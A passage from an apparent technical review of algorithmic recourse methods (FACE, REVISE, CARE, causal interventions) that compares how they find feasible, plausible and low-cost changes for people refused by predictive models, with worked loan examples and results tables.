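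Some rules require more knowledge than that. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) propose in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that experts state these rules in ordinary language and a programmer then turn them into equations. Markou and colleagues combine experts' rules with links between features that an algorithm infers from statistical patterns in the data. They treat the inferred links as less binding than the experts' rules, which seems wise because a pattern in the data may not reflect what happens when somebody acts.

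Experts may also disagree about which rules to include. Kothari and colleagues suggest running the test with only the rules that everyone accepts. If a person has no recourse under those rules, the disagreement doesn't change the result, because adding a rule can only remove options.

Limits on how far a feature can change are harder to justify than limits on the direction of change. For monthly income, Ustun and colleagues used a menu of 101 values between $0 and $23,000, the same for everyone in the data. The program could therefore advise someone earning $2,000 a month to earn $23,000, and only the cost assigned to that change discourages it. They chose loose limits because tight ones can make the program wrongly report that someone has no recourse, whereas a drastic change at least shows up as a high cost. Some limits are still needed. Without them, any linear model that gives weight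 to a changeable feature would approve anyone who changed it enough, for example by raising their income from $50,000 to $1 million, so it would be pointless to ask whether someone has recourse.

### Ways of imposing the rules

A method can apply the same rule at different stages of the search, and the guarantee depends on the stage:

| Where the rule applies | Does every suggestion obey it? | Does finding nothing prove there is no recourse? |
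|---|---|---|
| In the search space or an exact solver | Yes | Yes, if the search is exhaustive |
| As a hard limit in a gradient search | Yes, for rules on single features | No |
| As a penalty | Not necessarily | No |
| In the training of a generator | Only for features it copies unchanged | No |
| As a filter afterwards | Yes, for whatever gets through | No, unless the filter saw every possible action |

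*PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search space by using logical rules to generate the candidate changes. Its program uses five features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Age and sex stay fixed, education can move only to a neighbouring level, occupation can change only along predefined career moves, and weekly hours can change only by limited steps. The program tries combinations of changes only if no single change works.

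In a test on 1,000 people, every counterfactual from PACE satisfied the rules, compared with 4.2% of those from DiCE and 2.7% of those from an unrestricted random search. (Iakovets and colleagues call this share "plausibility", but it measures what this report calls feasibility.) PACE's score is perfect by design, because it can only propose counterfactuals that satisfy the rules. The drawback is that PACE changed the prediction for fewer people than DiCE (74.2%) or the random search (77.8%), though some of that gap may reflect people who have no feasible route.

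Gradient searches, which adjust the profile step by step, can use hard limits too. *ElliCE* (2026) keeps a feature fixed by setting its part of the gradient to zero, and keeps a feature within a range by moving any value outside the range to the nearest permitted one. Both methods work reliably for single features, but a search that gets stuck still doesn't prove that no route exists.

A penalty lets the search break a rule at a price. For the rule that age can't fall, Markou and colleagues use

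$$\max(0,\ x_{\text{age}} - x'_{\text{age}}),$$

which is zero if the new age, $x'_{\text{age}}$, is the same or higher, and which grows with every year that the counterfactual takes off. Their method, FCx, doesn't apply this penalty to each applicant's search. It uses it to train a generator, a neural network that turns a refused profile into a code and the code into a new profile. The training also rewards counterfactuals that get approved, stay close to the original and change few features. Immutable features such as race never pass through the generator's changes, because the method copies them back from the original profile. That part of the guarantee is exact.

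The abstract describes FCx as "guaranteeing feasibility", but the share of counterfactuals that obeyed the rule under test ranged from 74.91% to 94.59% across four datasets. The lowest figure was for the rule that age can't fall, on census data, where about a quarter of the counterfactuals made the person younger. That was better than the 65.36% from the similar method by Mahajan and colleagues, and far better than the 11.65% from DiCE. But a program could satisfy this rule every time by resetting any lower age to the original, although it would then have to check that the model's output was still favorable. The advantage of a trained generator is speed, since it doesn't run a new search for each applicant.

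Sabu and colleagues handle rules on single features differently from rules that link features. They learn the distribution of approved profiles and shift it towards the applicant's own profile. They remove the values that single-feature rules forbid from the distribution, so no sample can break those rules. This doesn't work for rules that link features, so the method draws samples and discards any that break those rules or fail to get approval. In their tests, it found recourse for every person within a fixed number of samples.

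### When no feasible change exists

Suppose the loan applicant's employer never gives raises above 10%, so income can rise by at most 4.8. The applicant can save at most 6 more and needs the money now, so tenure can't change at all. In a linear model the gains simply add up, and the best the applicant can do is push every feature to its limit:

$$1 \times 4.8 + 0.5 \times 6 + 4 \times 0 = 7.8 < 8.$$

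The score can't get above 69.8, so no recourse exists and there is no need to try combinations. Ustun and colleagues prove that the same test works for any linear model in which each feature has its own range. They also prove that using menus never rules out recourse that exists, as long as each menu includes both ends of the range.

If the applicant can wait six months, tenure adds 2 points and the largest possible gain rises to 9.8, which is enough for a feasible counterfactual to exist. Under the same scaled L1 distance, the nearest one combines the full six months of tenure, the full $4,800 raise and $2,400 more in savings, for a gain of 2 + 4.8 + 1.2 = 8 points at a distance of 0.52. Without the limits, the nearest counterfactual changed one feature instead of three, adding two years in the job at a distance of 0.40.

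Step sizes can rule out this option again. If the lender counts only completed years, six months add nothing and the applicant is back at 69.8. The result also depends on the limits set for each change. A raise of $5,000 instead of $4,800 would have been enough without any waiting, so a proof that no recourse exists can be wrong if the assumed ranges are wrong.

More complicated models don't allow this addition. Kothari and colleagues instead list every profile that a person can reach through permitted actions, which they call the reachable set, and run the model on each one. If the model approves any of them, the person has recourse. If the list is complete and the model rejects them all, the person has none. If the list is incomplete and the model approves none of the profiles on it, the method gives no answer.

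Their illustration has two yes-or-no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older, and both can only change from no to yes. Someone with a yes on both can't change either one. Of the 42 people like this in the example, 27 failed to repay, so the most accurate model refuses all 42, including the 15 who repaid, and none of the 42 can change the decision.

Reachable sets grow exponentially with the number of features. To keep them manageable, Kothari and colleagues split the features into groups that no rule links, and list the reachable values for each group separately. Since the sets don't depend on the model, an auditor can compute them once and use them to compare many models. The auditor may not need to query the model at all. A model that refused everyone in a reachable set would wrongly refuse all the good borrowers in it. So if a model wrongly refuses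 5% of good borrowers, and 8% of good borrowers lie within someone's reachable set, the model must approve at least one profile in that set.

Using only rules that apply to everybody, they found the following shares of refused people with no recourse:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
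| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

Logistic regression is a linear model, while the other two combine many decision trees. On the home equity data, the two tree models were about equally accurate, so a lender could choose XGBoost and leave fewer people without recourse.

The same tests show why filtering afterwards isn't enough. With XGBoost on the home equity data, DiCE found no action for 42.7% of the people refused. About half of them had recourse that DiCE missed and the rest had none, but you can't tell from the program's error message which group a person is in.

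### Samples and whole groups

Nobody can list every reachable profile if features such as income vary continuously. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, draw random samples from the permitted actions instead. If at least a share $\tau$ of these actions led to approval, the probability that $n$ samples would all miss is at most $(1-\tau)^n$. To bring that below a chosen error rate $\alpha$, the test needs

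$$n > \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(1-\tau)}.$$

With $\tau$ at 1% and $\alpha$ at 5%, 299 refusals in a row are enough for the test to report a prediction as effectively fixed. This shows that fewer than 1% of permitted actions work, but doesn't prove that none does. Suppose the loan applicant can wait three months instead of six. The best possible gain is then 8.8, so approval is possible, but only about 0.6% of the permitted actions lead to it. With enough samples, the test would report this prediction as effectively fixed. An applicant who knew the scoring rule could still find an action that works, because people don't choose their actions at random.

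Cheon and colleagues applied the test to 29,400 defendants in New York, using a model that predicted rearrest within three years. They deliberately made the action set generous, letting defendants clear their criminal history and join more programmes. Even so, 17.3% of those predicted to be rearrested couldn't get a different prediction. The researchers then relaxed one rule at a time. Letting age at release or drug abuse vary allowed the most predictions to change, so the model was relying on these features more than on criminal history. This kind of check can show developers which features they could remove.

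Testing people one at a time can still miss somebody who isn't in the data. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, prove results for whole groups under a linear model. Their proof resembles the loan calculation, where the applicant's original limits were 4.8 on income, 6 on savings and 0 on tenure. Anyone with the same limits and no more income, savings or tenure than this applicant starts at 62 or lower, so they can't get above 69.8. One inequality covers all of them, including people who haven't applied yet. Lawless and colleagues search for the largest such group using Farkas' lemma, a theorem that any unsolvable set of linear inequalities has a weighted sum that is plainly contradictory.

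On the home equity data, Cheon and colleagues examined 155 groups of people who shared the same fixed characteristics. Checking only the people in the training data wrongly cleared 37.4% of the groups, even though each of those groups included possible applicants with no recourse. They also examined a public score that Pennsylvania developed for use in sentencing, with rules that let everything change except age and gender, including the whole criminal record. The method found two groups that could never count as low risk. According to Cheon and colleagues, the score predicts that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his record, and periodic outside audits had missed this.

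### How many changes would work?

A yes-or-no test can't distinguish someone who has many routes from someone who has one. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun therefore give each feature a responsiveness score, the share of permitted changes to that feature that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x+a) = \text{approve} \;\big|\; a \in A_j(x)\big),$$

where $f$ is the model and $A_j(x)$ contains the actions that change feature $j$, together with any knock-on effects. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve the person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age can't change and scores 0.

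These scores measure, rather than distance, how much room for error a feature leaves, which the nearest counterfactual doesn't show. In one real case, an applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they cut this to between 65.1% and 67.7%, or to below 50.4%, but not to anything in between. An applicant who did more than the nearest counterfactual required, for example by cutting it to 55%, could therefore be refused again.

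The scores can all be zero even when recourse exists, as they are for the loan applicant. With the six-month wait, income, savings and tenure can add at most 4.8, 3 and 2 points respectively. None reaches the required 8 alone, so each scores zero, but the three together are enough. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun point out that all-zero scores can mean either that no recourse exists or that it requires several changes at once, and that a lender should check which. Among people refused by a linear model on the home equity data, 41.0% could get approval by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% had no recourse.

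They also tested SHAP, a method that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. American lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, and many use SHAP to choose them. For 77.3% of refused people, none of the four features that SHAP ranked highest could lead to approval if changed alone. Excluding unchangeable features from the ranking lowered this only to 70.3%. To give useful advice, a method therefore has to check which features can change, how far each one can move, and whether that would change the model's decision.

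### One list for everyone

All these tests depend on whose limits the action set describes. If a person has no recourse under rules that apply to everyone, adding personal limits can't create any. But if the rules do allow recourse, a particular person may still be unable to act on it. This is why Kothari and colleagues say that an audit with such rules should flag harmful models but not certify safe ones.

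Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, object to universal lists for this reason. They argue that in lending, nobody should assume that every applicant can change their income or the size of the loan they need. Within the general set of actions, they define a smaller set for each person, with limits that the person states. In their experiments, excluding the features that individuals couldn't change made it substantially harder to find valid recommendations. So some of the recourse that a general list appears to offer is out of reach for the person who receives it. For example, a list might allow six more months of job tenure, which an applicant can't complete if their contract ends sooner.

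## The case for realistic profiles and gradual paths

Even if every change in a recommendation is permitted, the resulting profile may be one that nobody has. This is one reason Poyiadzi and colleagues, who developed FACE, object to recommending the nearest point across the decision boundary. In their example, a life insurer refuses an applicant with a severe disability and advises them to do more sports. They also object that an applicant may have no achievable route to a realistic target. For example, a lender might tell a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary, which may be hard without gaining skills first. Poyiadzi and colleagues call such advice impractical and "sometimes outright offensive".

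Proponents of realistic profiles and gradual paths would recommend an approved profile that resembles many real ones and that the person can reach through a series of small steps, each between profiles that also occur in the data. This profile may be farther from the person's current one than the nearest approved profile is.

Part of their argument, unrelated to effort, is that models tend to be less reliable where there are few training examples, especially close to the decision boundary. An applicant who moves into such a region might get the loan and then default on it. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) gives a similar reason, that different models disagree in sparse regions, and its method keeps the whole route from refusal to approval out of those regions.

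### How FACE finds a path

FACE needs a set of real profiles, such as a lender's past applicants. It then works as follows:

1. It builds a graph with one point for each profile, including the refused person's.
2. It links two points if the distance between them is at most a chosen limit, ε, and a set of conditions allows the move. The conditions can prevent sex from changing or age from falling.
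3. It gives each link a weight, which is higher for longer links and for links that cross sparsely populated regions.
4. It marks the acceptable end points. These are profiles that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie where the data are dense enough.
5. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the cheapest route through a network, to reach the acceptable end point with the lowest total weight.

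In the experiments, the weight of the link between profiles $x_i$ and $x_j$ was

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat{p}\Big(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\Big)\, d(x_i, x_j),$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\hat{p}$ is the estimated density, a number between 0 and 1 that says how common profiles are around a given point. FACE measures it at the midpoint of the link. If the density there is close to 1, the link costs almost nothing. As the density approaches 0, the cost grows without limit.

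Applicants can also set their own limits. Someone who won't consider a divorce, for instance, can exclude every link that involves one. But the graph can take a lot of memory to store. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a widely used implementation needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records. The 30,000 credit card holders in the experiment by Ustun and colleagues would require 900 million entries. The 2022 paper's experiments therefore ran FACE on a sample of the data, which saves memory but also removes possible intermediate steps.

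### A farther target that wins

Suppose the invented lender has three past applicants who are similar to the refused one:

| Profile | Income | Savings | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | $48,000 | $12,000 | 2 | 62 |
| Big raise | $56,000 | $12,000 | 2 | 70 |
| After six months | $49,600 | $14,000 | 2.5 | 66.6 |
| After a year | $51,200 | $16,000 | 3 | 71.2 |

FACE can recommend only profiles in its data, so it can't recommend two more years in the job with nothing else changed, which was previously the nearest approval. Under the same scaled L1 distance, the big raise is 0.5 away and the profile after a year is 0.6 away, so a method that picks the nearest approved profile in the data would recommend the raise.

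Now set ε to 0.5. Only three pairs are close enough to link. Suppose that few past applicants fall between the applicant and the big raise, while many fall along the slower route:

| Link | Distance | Density at midpoint | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant to big raise | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| Applicant to six months | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Six months to a year | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The slower route has a total weight of 0.57, about a quarter of the raise's, so FACE recommends it. FACE would recommend the raise only if the density at the raise's midpoint were above about 0.32.

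The result also depends on ε. At 0.4, the link to the big raise disappears, however dense the region in between. Below 0.3, the applicant has no links, so FACE returns nothing. Poyiadzi and colleagues show the same sensitivity on an artificial dataset, where FACE found no counterfactual with strict settings, a good one with looser settings, and a bad one with even looser settings.

These densities, like the MADs that scaled the distances, describe other people, not this applicant. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE only on the artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight by way of other zeros. They left it to later work to find out whether the recommended changes match the ones people really make.

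*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) develops the idea further by treating sparse regions as obstacles and looking for the shortest path around them. All such methods still depend on the assumption that a person can follow a well-populated route.

### Searching a compressed version of the data

An alternative is to learn what realistic profiles look like and generate new ones. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a profile into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder turns a code back into a profile. Because the decoder has learned from real profiles, its outputs should tend to resemble them.

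Their method, REVISE, starts from the refused person's code and adjusts it step by step to minimise

$$\ell\big(f(G(z)), \text{approve}\big) + \lambda\, d\big(x, G(z)\big).$$

Here $z$ is the code, $G$ is the decoder, $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is a penalty that shrinks as the model gets closer to approving. The second term keeps the decoded profile near the original, $x$. The search stops once the model approves. It resembles the search by Wachter and colleagues, but changes the code instead of changing the features directly.

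Joshi and colleagues compared REVISE with the program by Ustun and colleagues on credit card data. For one client whom a linear model predicted would default, the older program recommended raising the latest payment from $80 to $6,010 and changing marital status. Joshi and colleagues consider such large jumps unrealistic. REVISE suggested smaller changes to seven features, including cutting the total months overdue from 12 to about 1. But the client can't undo late payments already on record. Across clients, REVISE changed a median of nine features, compared with two for the older program.

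REVISE can also produce impossible profiles. With a neural network as the model, it gave the same client a latest bill of $2,060 but a highest bill over the past six months of $1,549. Joshi and colleagues point out this contradiction and also note that REVISE doesn't order the changes, so a person with nine changes to make has to work out the order alone.

Downs, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *CRUDS*, identify three ways in which this kind of search can fail even if the autoencoder has learned the data well:

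- It stops as soon as the decision changes, which may be in the empty space between a cluster of refused people and a cluster of approved ones.
- It crosses the nearest stretch of the boundary instead of heading for where approved people are common.
- It gets stuck when the only realistic route to approval begins by moving away from the boundary.

Their own method splits the code into a part that predicts the decision and a part that doesn't. It keeps the second part, replaces the first with values typical of people who got the favourable outcome, and discards any result that breaks known constraints. On credit data, its counterfactuals satisfied all six causal constraints, while those from REVISE satisfied 69% on average. The discarding step may explain much of that gap. For one high-risk loan applicant, REVISE recommended becoming younger and borrowing more.

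### What plausibility costs

Moving to a more typical profile usually means moving farther, and can also mean changing things that nobody should be told to change. Rasouli and Yu (2021) show this in *CARE* by adding requirements to their program one at a time. Their example is a divorced 35-year-old woman who works in sales and whom the model predicts will earn at most $50,000. The nearest counterfactual changes only her capital gains. When the counterfactual must also resemble and connect to real high earners, she becomes a married executive who works 50 hours a week and whose family role is "Husband". Requiring her features to be consistent with one another then changes her sex to male to match that role.

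The same thing happened on average across 500 people:

| Requirements | Average distance | Features changed | User constraints broken per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close and valid | 0.04 | 1.72 | 0.09 |
| Also realistic | 0.10 | 3.04 | 0.35 |
| Also consistent | 0.10 | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Also within user constraints | 0.10 | 3.03 | 0.06 |

Requiring realistic profiles almost quadrupled the number of broken constraints. Rasouli and Yu explain that the nearest counterfactual usually leaves attributes like sex unchanged because switching a category adds a lot of distance. A search for typical high earners is more likely to change sex if most high earners in the data are men. Plausibility therefore can't replace the limits in an action set. FACE needs such limits too, and Poyiadzi and colleagues call this kind of knowledge "essential".

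Sabu and colleagues make the trade-off adjustable. Their method starts from $p^+$, the distribution of profiles with the favourable outcome, and tilts it towards the refused person's profile, $x$:

$$\tilde{p}(x') \;\propto\; p^+(x')\, \exp\big(-\delta \|x'-x\|_1 - \nu \|x'-x\|_0\big).$$

A larger δ favours closer profiles, and a larger ν favours changing fewer features. Suppose ν is ignored and there are two approved profiles, one at a distance of 1 and the other at a distance of 3, with the farther one four times as common. The method is four times as likely to draw the farther profile when δ is 0, but about 14 times as likely to draw the closer one when δ is 2.

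They compared their method with DiCE, MIO and LiCE. DiCE's counterfactuals were on average both farther away and less plausible than theirs on all three datasets. MIO minimises distance, and LiCE also minimises distance but considers how probable the resulting profile is. Each cell below gives the average distance, followed by an average implausibility score (the negative log-likelihood under $p^+$). Lower is better for both.

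| Dataset | MIO | LiCE | Sabu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 6.49 / 19.41 | 10.36 / 12.11 | 14.50 / 14.24 |
| German credit | 2.70 / 32.97 | 2.68 / 22.35 | 9.19 / 19.49 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 3.57 / 18.79 | 6.06 / 10.86 | 12.16 / 9.74 |

Plausibility adds more distance on some datasets than on others. On German credit, LiCE's profiles were far more plausible than MIO's at almost the same distance, but on the other two datasets they were 60% to 70% farther away. The newer method's profiles were farther away still, and on the income data they were also less plausible than LiCE's. The newer method offers more variety, since the ten counterfactuals that LiCE returned for each person were nearly identical. Its implausibility scores may be too favorable, because they come from the same distribution that the method samples from.

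Pushing the newer method towards closer profiles had drawbacks too. On the income data, raising δ from 0.6 to 4 cut the average distance from 13.40 to 9.73, but the share of people for whom the method found any recourse fell from 100% to 58%. A high δ concentrates the distribution around the person's own rejected profile, which leaves too few approved profiles to draw. On the Give Me Some Credit data, everyone still got a recommendation, but the recommendations became less plausible.

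*From Search to Sampling* (2025) reports that its generative method beat eight others on a score that combines validity, proximity and plausibility. Any such score depends on a choice about how much extra distance a gain in plausibility is worth, and none of these experiments consulted the people who would have to make the changes. In a user experiment discussed later, the closest counterfactuals did better than the plausible ones.

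### Finding the path first

The order of changes can matter as much as the changes themselves. Small, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of an intensive care patient who needs higher blood oxygen and must come off supplementary oxygen before discharge. Doing one before the other may be easier or more likely to succeed, but a counterfactual that lists both changes doesn't show which comes first.

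LocalFACE looks for a target only along routes that the data support. It examines the current profile's nearest neighbours and moves partway towards a close one that the model scores well. It repeats this until the model gives the desired result. It then builds a small graph of real profiles between the start and the target, favouring dense regions, and finds the shortest path through it. Each step uses only nearby records, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to expose its whole dataset.

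LocalFACE was applied to a model that predicts whether a patient is ready to leave intensive care, using records from a hospital in Bristol and a large American database. It found a path for all 2,806 test patients, in about half a second each. For a patient with signs of fever, the path involved lowering temperature and blood bicarbonate and taking the patient off mechanical ventilation. In a summary published under the same title, Small (2023) writes that in the paths, patients stayed on the ventilator until other signs, such as consciousness, had improved and stabilised.

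Other paths were harder to follow. A consultant had successfully discharged one patient whom the model judged not ready. This patient's path included a shorter stay in intensive care, which nobody can arrange after the fact, and, at one point, a return to the ventilator. Small and colleagues note that patients do go back on the ventilator in practice, and they suggest that the shorter stay could still prompt a doctor to reflect. The settings also allowed a patient's age to vary by about 25 years in either direction.

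These paths aren't treatment plans. Each record is a snapshot, so a path can join the states of several different patients, and none of them may have gone through the whole sequence. A lower temperature is also a result of treatment, and the data didn't include medication. Small and colleagues didn't assess with clinicians how useful the paths are, leaving that to later work. Small concedes that density is a flawed stand-in for what people can do, and suggests using time series or causal models instead.

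### Learning from changes that people made

The central objection, from Asemota and Hooker, is that density shows only that a profile is possible for somebody, while recourse requires one that this particular person could reach. For example, many people may earn $56,000 after two years in a job, but they may have started on higher pay, so their salaries don't show that anyone who earned $48,000 at that stage got an $8,000 raise.

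Their remedy is longitudinal data, which follow the same people over time. For each person $i$, they calculate the change $D_i$ between an earlier record and a later one. They then compare a proposed change, from $x$ to $x'$, with the $s$ most similar changes in the data:

$$L(x, x') = \min_{|I| = s}\; \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i \in I} \big\| (x' - x) - D_i \big\|.$$

The set $I$ picks out those $s$ changes. A low value means that several people changed in roughly the proposed way. The measure scales each feature by how much it tends to change over time, so altering something that rarely changes adds a lot of distance. It also reflects which changes happen together. People who change profession don't at the same time lengthen their tenure in the old job, so a counterfactual that requires both scores badly.

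They first used it to check counterfactuals from DiCE for hospital patients who a model predicted would develop acute respiratory failure. The data recorded each patient on admission and four hours later. When DiCE could change any of the 1,350 features, 74% of its counterfactuals altered something that hadn't changed for anyone in the data. Fewer than a third of patients got at least one counterfactual, out of ten, that was plausible by this measure. When DiCE could change only vital signs, all its counterfactuals were plausible by this measure, but it found them for only 120 of 229 patients.

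Asemota and Hooker then used the measure to generate counterfactuals for people whom a model expected to earn less than a threshold. They compared it with a version of the same program that looked for small changes to few features:

| Threshold | Version | Counterfactuals that changed the prediction | Changed an immutable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Small changes | 96% | 73% |
| $30,000 | Longitudinal | 90% | 0% |
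| $50,000 | Small changes | 93% | 84% |
| $50,000 | Longitudinal | 53% | 0% |

At the higher threshold, the longitudinal version found no valid counterfactual for 22% of people. One was a 33-year-old black woman who worked as a federal government executive. In the small-change version's counterfactuals, she became a white husband or a wife born in Scotland. In the longitudinal version's, she moved to a transport job and remained below the threshold. Both changes are useless as advice, and the failure may lie with the model, which Asemota and Hooker say had learned the lower average incomes of women and black people in the data.

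We can learn little from these results about how people's lives really change, because the income dataset has no follow-up records. Asemota and Hooker simulated those records by letting people change careers, gain education and get older. Their simulation never changed race, nationality or marital status, so unsurprisingly the longitudinal version didn't either. The hospital data did include real changes, but over only four hours.

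Better records of what happened to people still wouldn't show which changes they can bring about. Asemota and Hooker warn that longitudinal data don't show whether a change was intentional. Someone's income may have risen because a relative gave them a job. People who deliberately copy a change after receiving advice may also get different results.

### People who are rare in the data

Every method that relies on common profiles has trouble with people whose profiles are uncommon. In FACE, someone with no neighbours within ε has no links and gets no advice. Small and colleagues criticise FACE for overlooking under-represented groups this way. Raising ε reconnects these people, but only by allowing the larger jumps that a path is meant to avoid. LocalFACE has no fixed limit on distance and found a path for everyone in the hospital test, but an unusual patient's nearest neighbours may not be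 very similar to them.

Even among people who get advice, relying on density can favour the majority. Asemota and Hooker point out that if a model uses ethnicity, the data may be densest along routes taken by the ethnic majority, so members of minorities may get worse explanations. Holding ethnicity fixed prevents advice to change it, but also limits each person's path to points from others of the same ethnicity, and a small group may have too few points to form a path.

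The disabled insurance applicant faces the same problem. Without a rule to keep disability fixed, FACE could suggest a path through the profiles of people who have no disability. With the rule, it needs records of people with similar disabilities whom the insurer accepted. If the insurer has refused nearly all such people, FACE may find no path, even if some change would have led the model to accept this applicant. Personal limits can narrow the choice further, and Budde and colleagues found that strict limits can make recommendations substantially less plausible.

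## The case for costing actions instead of feature changes

Records of past changes don't show what effects a deliberate change would have. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues argue that a method must predict those effects to give advice. A single action often changes several of the features that a lender looks at. A method should therefore predict everything an action would change and recommend the easiest action that leads to approval, even if the resulting profile is farther from the applicant's current one than the nearest counterfactual is.

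### Two assumptions

According to Karimi and colleagues, anyone who presents the nearest counterfactual as advice makes two assumptions:

1. The differences between the person's profile and the counterfactual are a list of actions, and taking those actions will produce the counterfactual.
2. A larger distance means a higher cost.

Their first example is a home-seeker with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the bank balance and approves anyone whose total reaches $225,000, so this applicant is $25,000 short. A counterfactual that changes one feature needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose home-seekers save 30% of their salary. A $10,000 raise then also adds $3,000 to the balance, which increases the total by another $15,000 and makes up the shortfall. An applicant who held out for a salary of $100,000 would be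 seeking a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

In the second example, a team of rice farmers wants a higher yield, and the counterfactual puts their paddy at a higher altitude with everything else the same. But if the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, farmers who move uphill get a colder paddy than the one in the counterfactual, and the predicted yield may not improve.

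Karimi and colleagues prove that the first assumption holds in general only if the features a person acts on don't affect any others. Otherwise the person has to keep the other features from changing, which can be costly or impossible. The farmers, for example, could build a climate-controlled greenhouse to cancel the effect of the altitude. The temperature would then be the same in both profiles, so the distance between them would leave out the cost of the greenhouse. The second assumption fails here because the distance greatly understates the cost. It also fails for the home-seeker, but there the distance overstates the cost because it includes savings that follow from a raise without a separate action.

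### Predicting what an action will do

A structural causal model has one equation for each feature. The equation says how the feature's value results from other features and from a background factor, which stands for everything the data leave out. For the invented lender, suppose each extra $1,000 of income adds $400 to an applicant's savings. In thousands of dollars, the model is

$$\text{income} := U_1, \qquad \text{savings} := 0.4 \times \text{income} + U_2, \qquad \text{years in job} := U_3,$$

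where $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ are the background factors. The sign := means that the right side produces the left side and not the reverse. A higher income leads to more savings, but an inheritance that doubles someone's savings doesn't get them a raise. A correlation between income and savings has no such direction. Researchers often draw the model as a causal graph, with an arrow from each feature to every feature it directly affects. This graph has one arrow, from income to savings.

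In such a model, an action is an intervention, which replaces a feature's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. Karimi and colleagues predict its effect on a person in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose the loan applicant, with an income of 48, savings of 12 and 2 years in the job, gets the $8,000 raise:

1. Infer the background factors. An income of 48 would by itself give savings of 0.4 × 48 = 19.2. The applicant has only 12, so $U_2$ is −7.2. Something that isn't on file, perhaps a high rent, accounts for the shortfall.
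2. Apply the action by replacing the first equation with income := 56.
3. Predict the result. With $U_2$ still at −7.2, savings become 0.4 × 56 − 7.2 = 15.2. Tenure stays at 2 years, so the score is 56 + 7.6 + 8 = 71.6.

The applicant needs only 70, so this raise is larger than necessary. Each extra $1,000 of income adds 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 points, so a raise of about $6,670 is enough (8 / 1.2 = 6.67).

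The same steps work for any number of features. If the background factors simply add to the equations, as they do here, the new value of feature $i$ is

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} x_i + \delta_i & \text{if the person acts on feature } i,\\ x_i + f_i(\text{new causes}) - f_i(\text{old causes}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f_i$ is the part of the equation that depends on other features. The search for advice then becomes

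$$\min_{a}\ \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x(a)) \neq h(x), \quad a \in \mathcal{F}, \quad x(a) \in \mathcal{P}.$$

This is the general problem from the first section with two changes. The profile $x(a)$ that the three steps predict replaces $x+\delta$, and the cost covers only the person's actions, not the changes those actions cause.

For the loan applicant, keep the earlier scaled L1 distance and apply it only to the feature the person acts on. The $6,670 raise then costs 6.67 / 16 = 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the $8,000 raise. But the smaller raise also brings $2,670 in savings, so the new profile is 0.55 away from the old one. The applicant ends up farther away than the counterfactual with the $8,000 raise and does less to get there. (Two more years in the job, at 0.40, is still slightly cheaper than either, as long as nothing else changes in that time.)

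Karimi and colleagues prove that, if the causal model is correct, the lowest-cost action never costs more than making the changes in a nearest counterfactual, provided those changes are permitted and achieve the desired outcome. This is almost true by definition, because the search for the lowest-cost action also considers those changes.

### Which actions to allow

Replacing an equation isn't always a realistic way to describe an action. Someone who borrows money from family to increase their bank balance will usually keep saving from their salary, and an insulin injection doesn't stop the body from regulating its own insulin. Karimi and colleagues therefore also allow additive interventions, which add an amount to a feature and leave its equation in place. One of the loan applicant's original options combined a $4,000 raise with $8,000 more in savings. If the applicant keeps saving as before,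 $1,600 of that comes from the raise, and a gift of $6,400 covers the rest.

The causal view also separates features that can't change from features that people can't change directly. People can't set their own credit score, but it may rise if their salary or savings increase. A method that fixes every feature outside a person's direct control would miss these changes. Karimi and colleagues treat credit score as a feature that can change but can't be acted on directly, and race as one that can't change at all.

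They also criticise the earlier causal method by Mahajan and colleagues, which penalises a counterfactual when a feature departs from the value its equation predicts. An applicant who adds a gift to their savings deliberately raises them above the predicted value, so the penalty discourages a good action. The penalty also favours changes to features that nothing else in the model affects, and these are often features like age, gender and birthplace.

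### How much effort it saved

To compare the two approaches, Karimi and colleagues divided the change in each feature that a person acts on by that feature's range in the data, then added up the results. By this measure, the home-seeker's $10,000 raise was about half as large a change as the nearest counterfactual, which added $5,000 to the bank balance.

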